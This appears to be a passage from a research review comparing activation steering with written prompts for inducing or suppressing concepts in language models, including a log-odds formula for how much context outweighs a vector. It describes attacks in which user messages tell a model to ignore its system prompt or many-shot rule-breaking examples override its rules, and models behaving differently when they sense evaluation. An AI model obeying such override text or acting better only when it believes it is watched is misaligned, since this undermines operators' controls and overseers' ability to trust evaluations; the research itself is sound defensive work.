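Most of the experiments so far tested either a warning or a vector, but a few studies have used both on the same concepts in the same models. In these, a prompt usually controlled the model better than a vector did, until later text told the model to disregard the prompt.

### AxBench: putting a concept into an answer

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of making a model write about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and steered each at two layers, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, they collected 72 answers from GPT-4o mini that contain it and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma model itself. They trained the steering methods on these examples. For the prompting method, a language model wrote an instruction to bring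 up the concept, and the researchers put that instruction before the user's request.

A language model then judged the answers to ordinary requests. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a vector that produces gibberish about the concept gets no credit for including it. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five requests and tested it on five others. This helped the steering methods a little, since the prompt had no strength to tune.

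The table shows some of the results, averaged over the two layers of each model.

| Method | What it does | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Asks for the concept in text | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to the prompt's activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | Trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one steering vector to detect and induce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
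| Difference in means | Adds the vector described in the first section | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the vector of one learned feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction a classifier uses | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting worked much better in the larger model than in the smaller one, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions. Difference-in-means steering did not improve in the larger model.

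The same vectors detected concepts very well. Wu and colleagues measured detection by the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Difference in means reached 0.942 and the linear probe 0.940, slightly above the 0.929 of a language model that judged the texts directly. So a direction can be very good at detecting a concept and still be nearly useless for putting that concept into text. This is another reason for caution about the probe results on forbidden concepts, which measured only whether a classifier could detect them.

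Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because of how the researchers chose the features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features using supervised data and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score. But LoRA scored well below prompting in Gemma-2-9B.

### RePS: turning the vectors against a concept

AxBench tested only whether a method can induce a concept. Four months later, a team with the same lead author tested suppression as well. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, introduced a way to train steering vectors called reference-free preference steering, or RePS. Each training example contains a request, an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that includes the concept. With the vector added, training raises the probability of yᶜ relative to y:

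Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|)·log p(yᶜ) − (1/|y|)·log p(y)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a much lower probability than the ordinary one. A second term, Δ⁻, reverses the roles of the two answers and uses the model with the vector's direction removed. Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ is the sigmoid function.

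For example, if β = 1 and the average log probability per token is −2 for the concept answer and −1 for the ordinary one, then Δ⁺ is −1 and its term in the loss is 1.31. If training swaps the two values, Δ⁺ becomes 1 and that term falls to 0.31.

The removal step is a one-sided version of ablation. For a unit vector v, it replaces an activation h with h − max(h·v, 0)v, so it differs from ordinary ablation only when h·v is negative. With v = (0.6, 0.8), for example, the activation (−1, 0) has a component of −0.6 along v. The removal step leaves this activation unchanged, whereas ordinary ablation would raise the component to zero. In the suppression tests, however, Wu and colleagues added the vector with a negative strength instead of using the removal step.

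The suppression tests used requests that a language model had rewritten to draw out the concept. For the prompting method, GPT-4o mini wrote a system prompt telling the model to avoid any content related to the concept. Scoring works as in AxBench, except that the concept rating is subtracted from 2, so an answer free of the concept gets a 2 on that rating. The table includes vectors trained with an older method that only makes answers containing the concept more likely.

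| Model and layer | Prompt | Vector, older training | Vector, RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Prompting suppressed the concept better than steering in every row of the table. If the system prompt primed the model to produce the concept, this weakened suppression less than whatever limited the steering vectors. RePS improved suppression only in the two Gemma-3 models.

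However, the combined score can't show that the prompt removed more of the concept. Suppose a vector removes the concept completely but makes the answer less relevant and less fluent, with ratings of 2, 1 and 1. It scores 1.2, while a prompt that leaves a trace of the concept in an otherwise perfect answer, with ratings of 1, 2 and 2, scores 1.5. The prompt gives the better answer overall, but an engineer who must keep the concept out should prefer the vector.

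Relative to the prompts, the vectors also did worse at suppressing concepts than at inducing them. In the layer-20 test of Gemma-2-2B, the RePS vector scored 83% as high as the prompt at inducing a concept and 67% as high at suppressing it. The gap was smaller in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20 (83% and 76%), and there was none in Gemma-3-27B (82% in both tests). Across all six settings, suppression was relatively weaker in four and about equal in two. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different requests and ratings. The difference may arise because a model can reach a concept by several routes, so pushing along one direction may be enough to induce it but not to block it.

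### When later text argues against the instruction

Wu and colleagues then tested what happens when the context opposes the suppression. They switched to 20 concepts that a program can check, similar to "include a telephone number in your response", and trained a vector for each. In one test, the user's message told the model not to follow its system prompt. In another, the context included a long series of questions with answers that broke the rule.

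They also tried placing the written rule after the user's message, where it would be the last thing the model read. These are the scores for the first test in the two larger models:

| Method | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Written rule after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, older training | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

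The RePS vector scored about twice as high as the better of the two prompts in the 12B model, and nearly three times as high in the 27B model. Wu and colleagues report that vectors were more robust in the two smaller models too. They suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to persuade to ignore their system prompt. The fall in the prompt's score from 0.427 to 0.275 fits that, but the RePS vector's score also fell, so something else about the larger model or its settings may have contributed.

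The difference between these scores and the earlier ones doesn't measure the effect of the hostile message alone, because the concepts and the way of checking them also changed. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the prompt's score fell from 1.297 to 0.427, but strict format rules may be harder to suppress than topics.

In both models, the RePS vector scored much higher at the earlier layer. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31. In Gemma-2-2B, it scored 0.808 at layer 10 and 0.557 at layer 20. The 20 concepts were the same at both layers, so different concepts can't explain the gap, as they could in the earlier test. A later edit leaves more of the network to process the hostile message normally.

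In the test with a series of rule-breaking answers, the vector did far better on Gemma-3-12B than a written rule at the beginning of the context, especially as the series grew longer. A written rule after the user's message did about as well as the vector, although in the first test it scored even lower than a rule at the beginning. Wu and colleagues also found that when the rule comes after the user's message, the model tends to reveal it in its answer, which matters if the instructions are confidential.

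For these long contexts, the researchers steered only the last 100 tokens before the answer and the answer itself, so most of the rule-breaking examples kept their original keys and values and the model could still attend to them. The vector still worked, at least at the lengths tested. A later section gives a formula for how many examples it takes to outweigh a vector of a given strength.

The vector probably has the advantage because later text can't directly cancel it. A message can tell the model to ignore an instruction in the context or draw attention away from it, but the system adds the vector at every steered token whatever the message contains. Bao and colleagues' experiment in the first section is consistent with this, since text forbidding a concept hardly weakened a vector that promoted it throughout the sequence. Neither RePS test put the opposing text in a retrieved document.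 The CounterSteer defence, described in a later section, deals with that case.

### Why a prompt acts more selectively

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason that prompting usually beats steering. Their idea was to treat a prompt as a kind of steering that the model performs on itself, and to measure it. They had a model write an answer with an instruction in the prompt, such as one to be sycophantic. Then they ran the model on the same answer without the instruction and compared the activations token by token:

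Δ = activation with the instruction − activation without it

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every steered token, so it can match the prompt only if Δ has the same direction and length at every token. The length clearly varies. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction to be sycophantic changed some tokens' activations strongly and others' hardly at all. Heyman and Vandeputte saw the same pattern for other traits and models.

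Attention can produce this kind of variation. An instruction affects the answer's tokens only through attention, and how much each token takes from it depends on that token's query. A constant vector is the same for every token, so if it is strong enough for the tokens that need a large change, it also disturbs those that need none.

Their remedy is to calculate a separate strength for each token from the token's own activation:

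h′ = h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = max(h·w + b, 0)

The steering vector is z, and α is an overall strength that the engineer sets. Training finds z, w and b. Suppose w = (0.5, 0), b = −1, z = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 2. For h = (4, 2), λ is 0.5·4 − 1 = 1, so the method adds 2z and the result is (5.2, 3.6). For h = (1, 5), 0.5·1 − 1 = −0.5 is negative, so λ is 0 and the activation doesn't change. For h = (8, 0), λ is 3 and the method adds 6z.

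The researchers generated the training data by prompting the model. For the tests on personality traits, they kept only coherent answers in which the prompt had produced the trait. They then trained the method either to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused or to make the prompted answers more likely. The result, which they call a prompt steering replacement, can work at one layer or all of them.

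To compare steering and prompting fairly on personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones. The scores below measure how strongly the answers expressed the trait, out of 100, averaged over evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Every steering method in the table except difference in means was trained to reproduce the prompt's activations.

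| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-specific strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Token-specific strengths helped at a single layer, by 9 to 25 points. When the method steered all layers, they made little difference, and in the smallest model a constant strength did slightly better. Much of the improvement over ordinary steering therefore came from better training and from steering every layer. (The difference-in-means vector steered only the answer, while the others also steered the question, but the researchers found no substantial difference between the two choices.)

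The activations help explain why constant steering can work. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between the change each method made to the activations and the change the prompt made, divided by the length of the prompt's change. A perfect match scores 0, and no steering scores 1. Methods that steer one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so they were further from the prompt's effect than no steering, but they fell below 1 in later layers. The later layers seem to undo part of a crude edit and redistribute the rest.

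On AxBench, the all-layer version with token-specific strengths scored higher than the prompt, with 0.871 against 0.731 in Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 in Gemma-2-9B. It scored higher because its answers included the concept more fully, but in the smaller model this made them noticeably less relevant to the user's request. When only one layer of Gemma-2-9B was steered and both methods learned to reproduce activations, token-specific and constant strengths scored almost the same, at 0.900 and 0.903.

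These results show that steering can match a prompt at adding a trait or concept. They are weaker evidence about suppression, which the trait and AxBench tests didn't measure. Selective steering may also help with suppression, because an unwanted concept usually comes up at only a few tokens. Ablation is already somewhat selective, since it removes a large component where the concept is strong and almost nothing where it is absent.

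### Using a vector and a prompt together

Heyman and Vandeputte also tested instructions about the format of an answer, where an engineer could use the instruction, a vector or both. The vector was applied at one layer, its strength varied by token, and it was trained to make the prompted answers more likely. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the instruction, with a coherence score out of 100 in brackets.

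| Model | Neither | Prompt | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9 (92.4) | 72.5 (84.6) | 62.8 (89.1) | 89.8 (82.2) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6 (94.3) | 66.8 (88.6) | 54.9 (89.5) | 83.2 (84.5) |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8 (90.5) | 61.8 (81.5) | 62.7 (87.6) | 85.5 (75.5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4 (96.6) | 85.7 (94.8) | 66.1 (95.5) | 93.1 (94.6) |

Using the vector and the prompt together worked better than using either alone in every model. The further drop in coherence, compared with the prompt alone, ranged from almost nothing in Gemma-2-9B to 6 points in Mistral-7B. The prompt alone also lowered coherence, and its answers were slightly less coherent than those from the vector alone. Some of this may come from the instructions, since an odd format can make any answer read less smoothly.

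If the same held for prohibitions, a system could use a warning for accuracy and add a vector that later text can't easily cancel. None of these studies tested that combination against hostile text.

### Where steering breaks down

Steering vectors suit some behaviours better than others. Five of the kinds of format instruction that Heyman and Vandeputte tested require a value, such as the number of sections in "Include two sections". A single vector for "sections" can't specify that number, but a prompt can. Without these instructions, their one-layer method beat prompting in two of four models, and their all-layer method beat it in three. Even then, training often failed to reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations, which suggests that some instructions need more than one direction.

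Prohibitions can raise the same problem. A rule against mentioning bears is easy to express as a direction, but "don't reveal the password unless the user is an administrator" depends on facts elsewhere in the context. A vector that makes the model less likely to output any password would also block an administrator's legitimate request.

More complex methods don't reliably solve this. In the RePS study, LoReFT, the most flexible type of activation edit, did far worse than a single vector at inducing concepts in the largest model (0.436 versus 1.269). Wu and colleagues suspect that a longer search for good training settings would have helped LoReFT.

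Steering strength is another difficulty. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that every increase in strength made answers follow the user's request less well, whatever the steering method. As strength increased, the rating for how much of the concept appeared in the answers rose and then fell at the earlier layers, but mostly kept rising at the later ones.

The same trade-off applies to coherence. In the trait experiments, one-layer difference-in-means steering scored 29 to 35 when its answers were as coherent as prompted ones. When Heyman and Vandeputte let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, steering scored 46 to 75. The right strength is harder to find when suppressing a concept, because a vector strong enough to garble an answer will usually remove the concept too, and a test that looks only for the concept would count this as success. Accuracy can also fall sharply, as it did in Bao and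 colleagues' arithmetic test.

Changing a vector's strength may change what the vector does, even within the range where answers stay fluent. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model towards only the first of four tasks, adding α₂v towards only the second, and so on. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment.

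This contradicts a common assumption that a larger multiple of a steering vector produces more of the same effect. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered for their own task but whose sum steered for a third, unrelated task, which contradicts the assumption that adding two vectors combines their effects. Both assumptions belong to the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space.

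Hewitt used an optimiser to build vectors that break the assumptions. His experiments show that the assumptions can fail, but not how often they fail for vectors that weren't designed to break them. Ordinary steering vectors may fit the assumptions better. Hewitt sees no reason to regard a difference in means as more natural than an optimised vector, and he points out that vectors trained by optimisation usually steer better. He accepts that some directions may really be linear.

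This result makes it risky to test a suppression vector at one strength and use it at another. An engineer who doubles a negative strength to make a model safer could get a different behaviour instead. It is just as risky to test two vectors separately, for example one against flattery and one against leaking passwords, and then apply both at once.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

All the comparisons above used models with at most 27 billion parameters. Anthropic also steers its largest models, and the clearest published use of this is in testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, making the results too favourable. Telling the model that it isn't in a test would bring up the idea of tests, and the model might not believe it. A steering vector can reduce the model's awareness of being tested without adding any text.

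Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes how the company tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June. It reports two experiments of this kind. In one, Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. In the other, it steered against the model's awareness that something will grade its work ("grader awareness"), which changed how Mythos 5 communicated in coding tasks. Grader awareness had increased during training, and it was lower in deployment than in training. The model didn't always state this awareness, so reading its output wouldn't have been enough to detect it.

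If steering against grader awareness changes a model's behaviour, the awareness probably influenced that behaviour. But the vector may have side effects, as Shih and colleagues' unnaturally long vectors and Hewitt's multi-purpose vector suggest. Steering with unrelated vectors of the same length is a useful control, because if they cause the same change, it can't be due to reduced awareness.

The problem seems to have grown since June. The forum writer cheema (2026) collected figures from Anthropic's later audits in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In these audits, an investigator with access to the model's internals looks for signs of evaluation awareness, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to be connected to a specific choice the model made. 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more,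 compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

cheema argues that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. A high score doesn't answer that, because the choice might have been the same without the awareness. Steering can test this directly by rerunning the same scenario with less awareness.

Anthropic has come close to confirming that it uses steering on a released model. When it released Fable 5 on June 9, it announced safeguards against people using the model to help build competing frontier models. In the original text, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the next day, Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Users would not see the intervention, which Anthropic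 expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Two days after the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard and rewrote the passage. According to the revised card, a classifier now detects such requests. In the Claude apps, an Opus model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's API blocks the request by default and gives a reason. The changelog confirms that an earlier version of the safeguard existed. But the original wording only listed possible methods, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic ever steered a user's conversation or inserted a hidden reminder into one.

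Written instructions in a released product are much better documented. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it could improve in some areas of child safety. The company largely dealt with both problems by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, while it worked on training changes for future models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the safety instructions in that system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests in single messages and over several turns.

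## How much context outweighs a steering vector

In the RePS tests, vectors remained more effective than written rules when later text opposed them. A vector might still fail if the context contained enough opposing text. Bigelow and colleagues, whose method for building steering vectors appears in the first section, measured how much is needed. They filled the context with examples of an unwanted behaviour, steered the model at many strengths, and fitted a formula that predicts whether the examples or the vector will determine the model's behaviour.

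### Adding up steering and evidence

The formula uses log odds, which the sigmoid function converts into probabilities. Log odds of 0 correspond to a 50% probability of the behaviour, −6 to about 0.25% and +6 to about 99.75%.

Bigelow and colleagues describe the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses. Under c, it should answer in a certain way, for example as a narcissist would. Under c′, it should not. Bayes' rule gives the log odds of c after the model has read a context x:

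log odds = log[p(c)/p(c′)] + log[p(x|c)/p(x|c′)]

The first term is the model's starting point, before it reads any examples. The second is the evidence, which is large when the context is much more probable under c than under c′.

Suppose the context contains N questions, each followed by a narcissist's answer. Every answer fits c and contradicts c′. If each one counted equally, the evidence would be proportional to N. But earlier studies found that language models learn less and less from each additional example, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume that the nth example adds about A/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Adding up N examples (by integrating from 0 to N) gives

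A·N^(1−α)/(1−α) = γN^(1−α), where γ = A/(1−α)

If γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the first example adds 1.5 to the log odds, but the 16th adds only 1.5·(√16 − √15), or about 0.19.

The steering term comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which Hewitt's experiments in the previous section challenged. If the hypothesis holds, the log odds of a behaviour depend on the dot product of the activation h and the behaviour's direction d. Steering adds m·d to h, which changes the dot product by m·(d·d). For the vector d = (3, 4) from the first section, d·d is 25, so m = −0.1 lowers the dot product by 2.5. This shift doesn't depend on h, so it is the same in every context. Bigelow and colleagues write the shift as a·m and estimate a from the data, since a real steering vector only approximates the true direction.

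With b for the starting log odds, the whole model is

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior belief and the examples supply evidence. (One equation in the paper has its signs reversed, so read literally it would make the behaviour rarer with every example. The final formula and the data both go the other way.)

### The crossover point

The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass 0. Setting them to 0 gives γN^(1−α) = −(a·m + b), and solving for N gives the crossover point:

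N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

Bigelow and colleagues didn't publish their fitted values, so the numbers here are invented: a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5. Without steering, N* = (6/1.5)² = 16 examples. With m = −1 it is (8/1.5)², or about 28, and with m = −2 it is (10/1.5)², or about 44. The same values give these probabilities for the behaviour:

| Examples in context | No steering | m = −1 | m = −2 |
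|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 0.7% | 0.09% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% | 1.8% |
| 36 | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| 64 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.3% |

Steering at a fixed strength delays the unwanted behaviour but doesn't prevent it if examples supporting it keep accumulating in the context. The stronger vector cuts the probability of the behaviour from 50% to 1.8% with 16 examples, but makes almost no difference with 100.

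The vector changes the odds by the same factor in every row, though. With m = −2, it divides them by e⁴, or about 55. An engineer who tested with an empty context would find the behaviour very rare with or without the vector, and would learn little about how many examples it takes to overcome the vector. To find that out, the engineer would have to measure the log odds or test with long contexts.

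The crossover also depends on how unlikely the behaviour was to begin with. If b were −3 instead of −6, it would take 4 examples to bring out the behaviour without steering and about 22 with m = −2, half as many as before. A vector that works well against a rare behaviour may give much less protection against a common one.

Because later examples add less evidence, each increase in steering strength produces a longer delay than the one before. Going from m = 0 to −1 adds about 12 examples to the delay, from −1 to −2 adds 16, and from −2 to −3 adds almost 20. If every example counted equally (α = 0), each step would add only 1.3 examples.

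The prediction that context eventually outweighs the steering vector depends on α being below 1. If the evidence from each new example shrank faster than 1/n, the total would level off, and a strong enough vector could outweigh any number of examples. The formula could fit well up to 128 examples, the most that Bigelow and colleagues tried, and still be wrong for thousands.

### Testing the formula on personas

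The experiment used five sets of 1,000 questions, each about a different persona: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question was "Is the following statement something you would say?" followed by a statement. The answer that fitted the persona was "Yes" for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so a model that always answered "Yes" would match the persona on only half of them.

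Bigelow and colleagues put between 0 and 128 of these questions in the context, written as earlier exchanges in which the model had answered in line with the persona. Then they asked a new question and measured the probability of the answer that fitted the persona. They tried 25 context lengths and 33 steering strengths from −10 to 10, with 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They applied the vector at the one layer where it worked best.

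For each model and persona, they fitted the formula's four numbers to 725 averages, covering 29 of the strengths. To test it, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. The correlations between predictions and measurements were:

| Model | Layer steered | Probability of the persona's answer | Crossover point |
|---|---|---|---|
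| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The March 2026 revision also shows steering and examples acting together in Llama-3.1-70B, and reports similar results for a task in which the examples mislabelled the sentiment of sentences.

These are very good fits for a formula with four numbers. The first column of correlations is the less demanding test, because the models adopted the personas after relatively few examples and many of the measured probabilities were close to 1. A formula can get a high correlation by predicting those correctly, even if it is somewhat wrong about the transition. The crossover correlations test the transition, but they don't measure the size of the errors, and would still be perfect if every predicted crossover were twice the true one.

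Leaving out a few strengths at a time is also a fairly easy test. The strengths between −1 and 1 were only 0.1 apart, so the test mostly checked whether the formula could fill small gaps between measurements. It didn't check predictions for context lengths, personas or models left out of the fit. An engineer who wants to know how much context will outweigh a new vector would first have to measure the model's behaviour at several strengths and context lengths.

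Bigelow and colleagues also found that the formula fits averages over many sequences better than it fits the raw data. If the average crossover is at 44 examples, some sequences will probably bring out the behaviour sooner. For a safety measure, those early failures may matter more than the average.

### Strengths and models for which the formula fails

The formula works only within a limited range of vector strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability followed the predicted curve from about −3 to 3 for the three harmful personas, and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the two about nihilism and meaning. Much stronger vectors pushed the model towards answering at random, with a 50% chance of each answer, even when the context contained many examples.

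Too much steering can therefore bring the unwanted answers back. Suppose a vector has reduced the persona's answers to 1%. According to the formula, more steering should make them rarer still, but if the model starts guessing, they rise to 50% on yes-or-no questions. In free text, a model steered this hard would more likely write nonsense.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain mathematically why adding steering to context must fail at large strengths. Before a model converts its last activation into word scores, it rescales the activation to a standard size. For example, rescaling the activation (3, 4) to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). Adding 100 times the vector (1, 0) before rescaling gives (103, 4), which rescales to about (0.999, 0.039), so almost nothing remains of the original activation. They prove that when every token is steered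 strongly enough, the word scores depend only on the vector, not on the prompt.

So no context can outweigh an extremely strong vector, but only because the model has stopped responding to the context at all.

At moderate steering strengths, their results support the formula. They analysed difference-in-means vectors in a simplified language model and found that the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the strength increases. They then tested 12 concepts, such as joy, evil and medicine, in 11 real models, and most of the curves were S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

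Taimeskhanov and colleagues also show that steering always makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths, this drop in performance grows with the square of the strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the drop. In the invented example, going from m = −1 to m = −2 raises the crossover from 28 to 44 examples, but would make the drop in general performance about four times as large.

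Some models don't fit the formula at any strength. Bigelow and colleagues found no clear effect of steering in Phi-4-mini. They suggest that the model may represent these personas in a non-linear way, or that their method didn't find the right vector. In the models where steering worked, it usually worked in only one or a few layers.

Steering and in-context examples may change the activations in different ways, even if their effects add up in the output. Bigelow and colleagues usually built their steering vectors from single questions, but also tried prompts that already contained examples of the persona. Adding one example made the vector point in a noticeably different direction. When they gave all the vectors the same length, the ones built with examples had a weaker effect.

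### Does the shift stay constant over a long conversation?

The term a·m doesn't depend on N, so a vector should lower the log odds by the same amount in a long context as in a short one. The persona experiment supports this, but its 128 short questions and answers probably amount to only a few thousand tokens. Two studies from October 2026 followed steered models through conversations, but both steered towards a concept, so they are only indirect evidence about suppression.

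In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the researchers steered Qwen3-8B through 20 turns, using follow-up questions general enough to suit any subject. They measured the share of replies that were fluent and contained the target concept. With difference-in-means steering, that share fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. It fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt, and from 93% to 80% with the study's new steering method.

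With the new method, the score for the concept alone rose from 95% to 98%, so the decline came from less fluent replies. The rise fits the formula, because each steered reply stays in the context as another example of the concept and adds to the effect of steering. But the formula predicts only how likely a behaviour is, and a vector can become unusable for other reasons.

*DIAL* (2026) tests another trained steering method on ten requests in a row, scoring answers on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. From the second turn on, answers scored 0.65 lower than answers to the same requests asked separately. By the tenth turn, the score was 0.75. When the researchers also trained the method on long contexts, its score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. The original method's decline is hard to explain if steering has a constant effect and earlier answers add evidence for the concept. But the score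 also measures fluency and relevance, so the decline doesn't prove the steering term shrank.

The formula could include an in-context warning in the same way as a vector. Suppose a warning lowers the log odds by 4, as much as the vector with m = −2. If its effect stayed constant, the crossover would also be at about 44 examples. But in Gamage's debugging sessions, several models broke a prohibition more often as the context grew. If the warning's effect had shrunk to 1 by about 22 examples, the crossover would come there instead. No one has fitted the formula to a warning, and the studies of conversations suggest that a vector's effect may not be constant either.

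### From examples to documents

A retrieved document has no obvious N, because it is not a list of questions and answers. The persona examples were also unusually direct evidence, because they appeared in the context as the model's own earlier answers and all supported the same behaviour. A document about narcissism might describe, quote or criticise narcissists without suggesting that the model should answer like one.

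Some of the same researchers later studied ordinary text in *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026). They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far on a scale from 0 to 10. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the main character dropped into a hole, then recovered when he rescued some creatures trapped there. A formula in which evidence only accumulates can't describe this fall and recovery. The researchers write that evidence varies enormously from text to text, which makes the process hard to model directly.

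Steering still shifted the model's ratings as it read. Difference-in-means vectors worked at a single layer, but vectors taken from linear probes had to be applied to seven layers at once because later layers corrected for a change at only one. Steering towards one emotion also affected others. For example, a vector for sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Similarly, a document about one subject could act as evidence for a related behaviour that it never mentions.

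Longer documents don't always supply more evidence, either. Geng, Chen and colleagues (*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, 2025) had models, without steering, read political texts and then answer questions about policy. With conservative texts, the models changed more of their answers as the texts grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. With progressive texts, most of the change came early. Counting relevant sentences wouldn't give a usable N, because when the researchers masked the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, the same as without masking.

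The power law is therefore unlikely to carry over to documents, but the addition might. If E is the total evidence from a document, the formula becomes

log odds = a·m + b + E

With the invented values and m = −2, the behaviour becomes more likely than not once E exceeds 10. One document could supply that much at once, leaving no gradual build-up to watch for. An engineer could test this version by measuring how much a document changes the log odds without steering, then checking whether the change is the same with the vector on. *Stories in Space* offers some qualitative support, but its ratings aren't log odds of a behaviour, and the researchers weren't trying to suppress anything.

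### When a steered model corrects itself

In the persona experiment, the researchers supplied the text that opposed the vector, but a model can also write such text itself. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that when steering pushed Llama-3.3-70B's answer off topic, the model sometimes wrote that the answer was off topic and returned to the question while the steering continued.

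McKenzie and colleagues asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered each answer towards an unrelated subject. Each steering vector was the direction of one sparse-autoencoder feature. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on first attempts. A language model then looked for places where the answer explicitly started again, and scored each attempt.

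In one example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama how to calculate probability while using a steering vector to push it toward the topic of body positions. Llama first explained that the method depends on whether one is standing or sitting. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

While steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. In four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families, under 1% of answers contained a successful correction. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The difference between the models could come from their size, architecture or training. The count also leaves out answers that drifted back to the question without an explicit correction, which may be more common in smaller models than explicit corrections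 are.

Corrections were most common in a narrow range of steering strengths. Weaker steering didn't take the model far enough off topic, and stronger steering made the text too repetitive for the model to recover. The type of vector mattered less. With vectors built from random Wikipedia articles, 3.6% of answers contained a successful correction, though that 3.6% was only about ten answers.

#### Noticing the vector or reading the text

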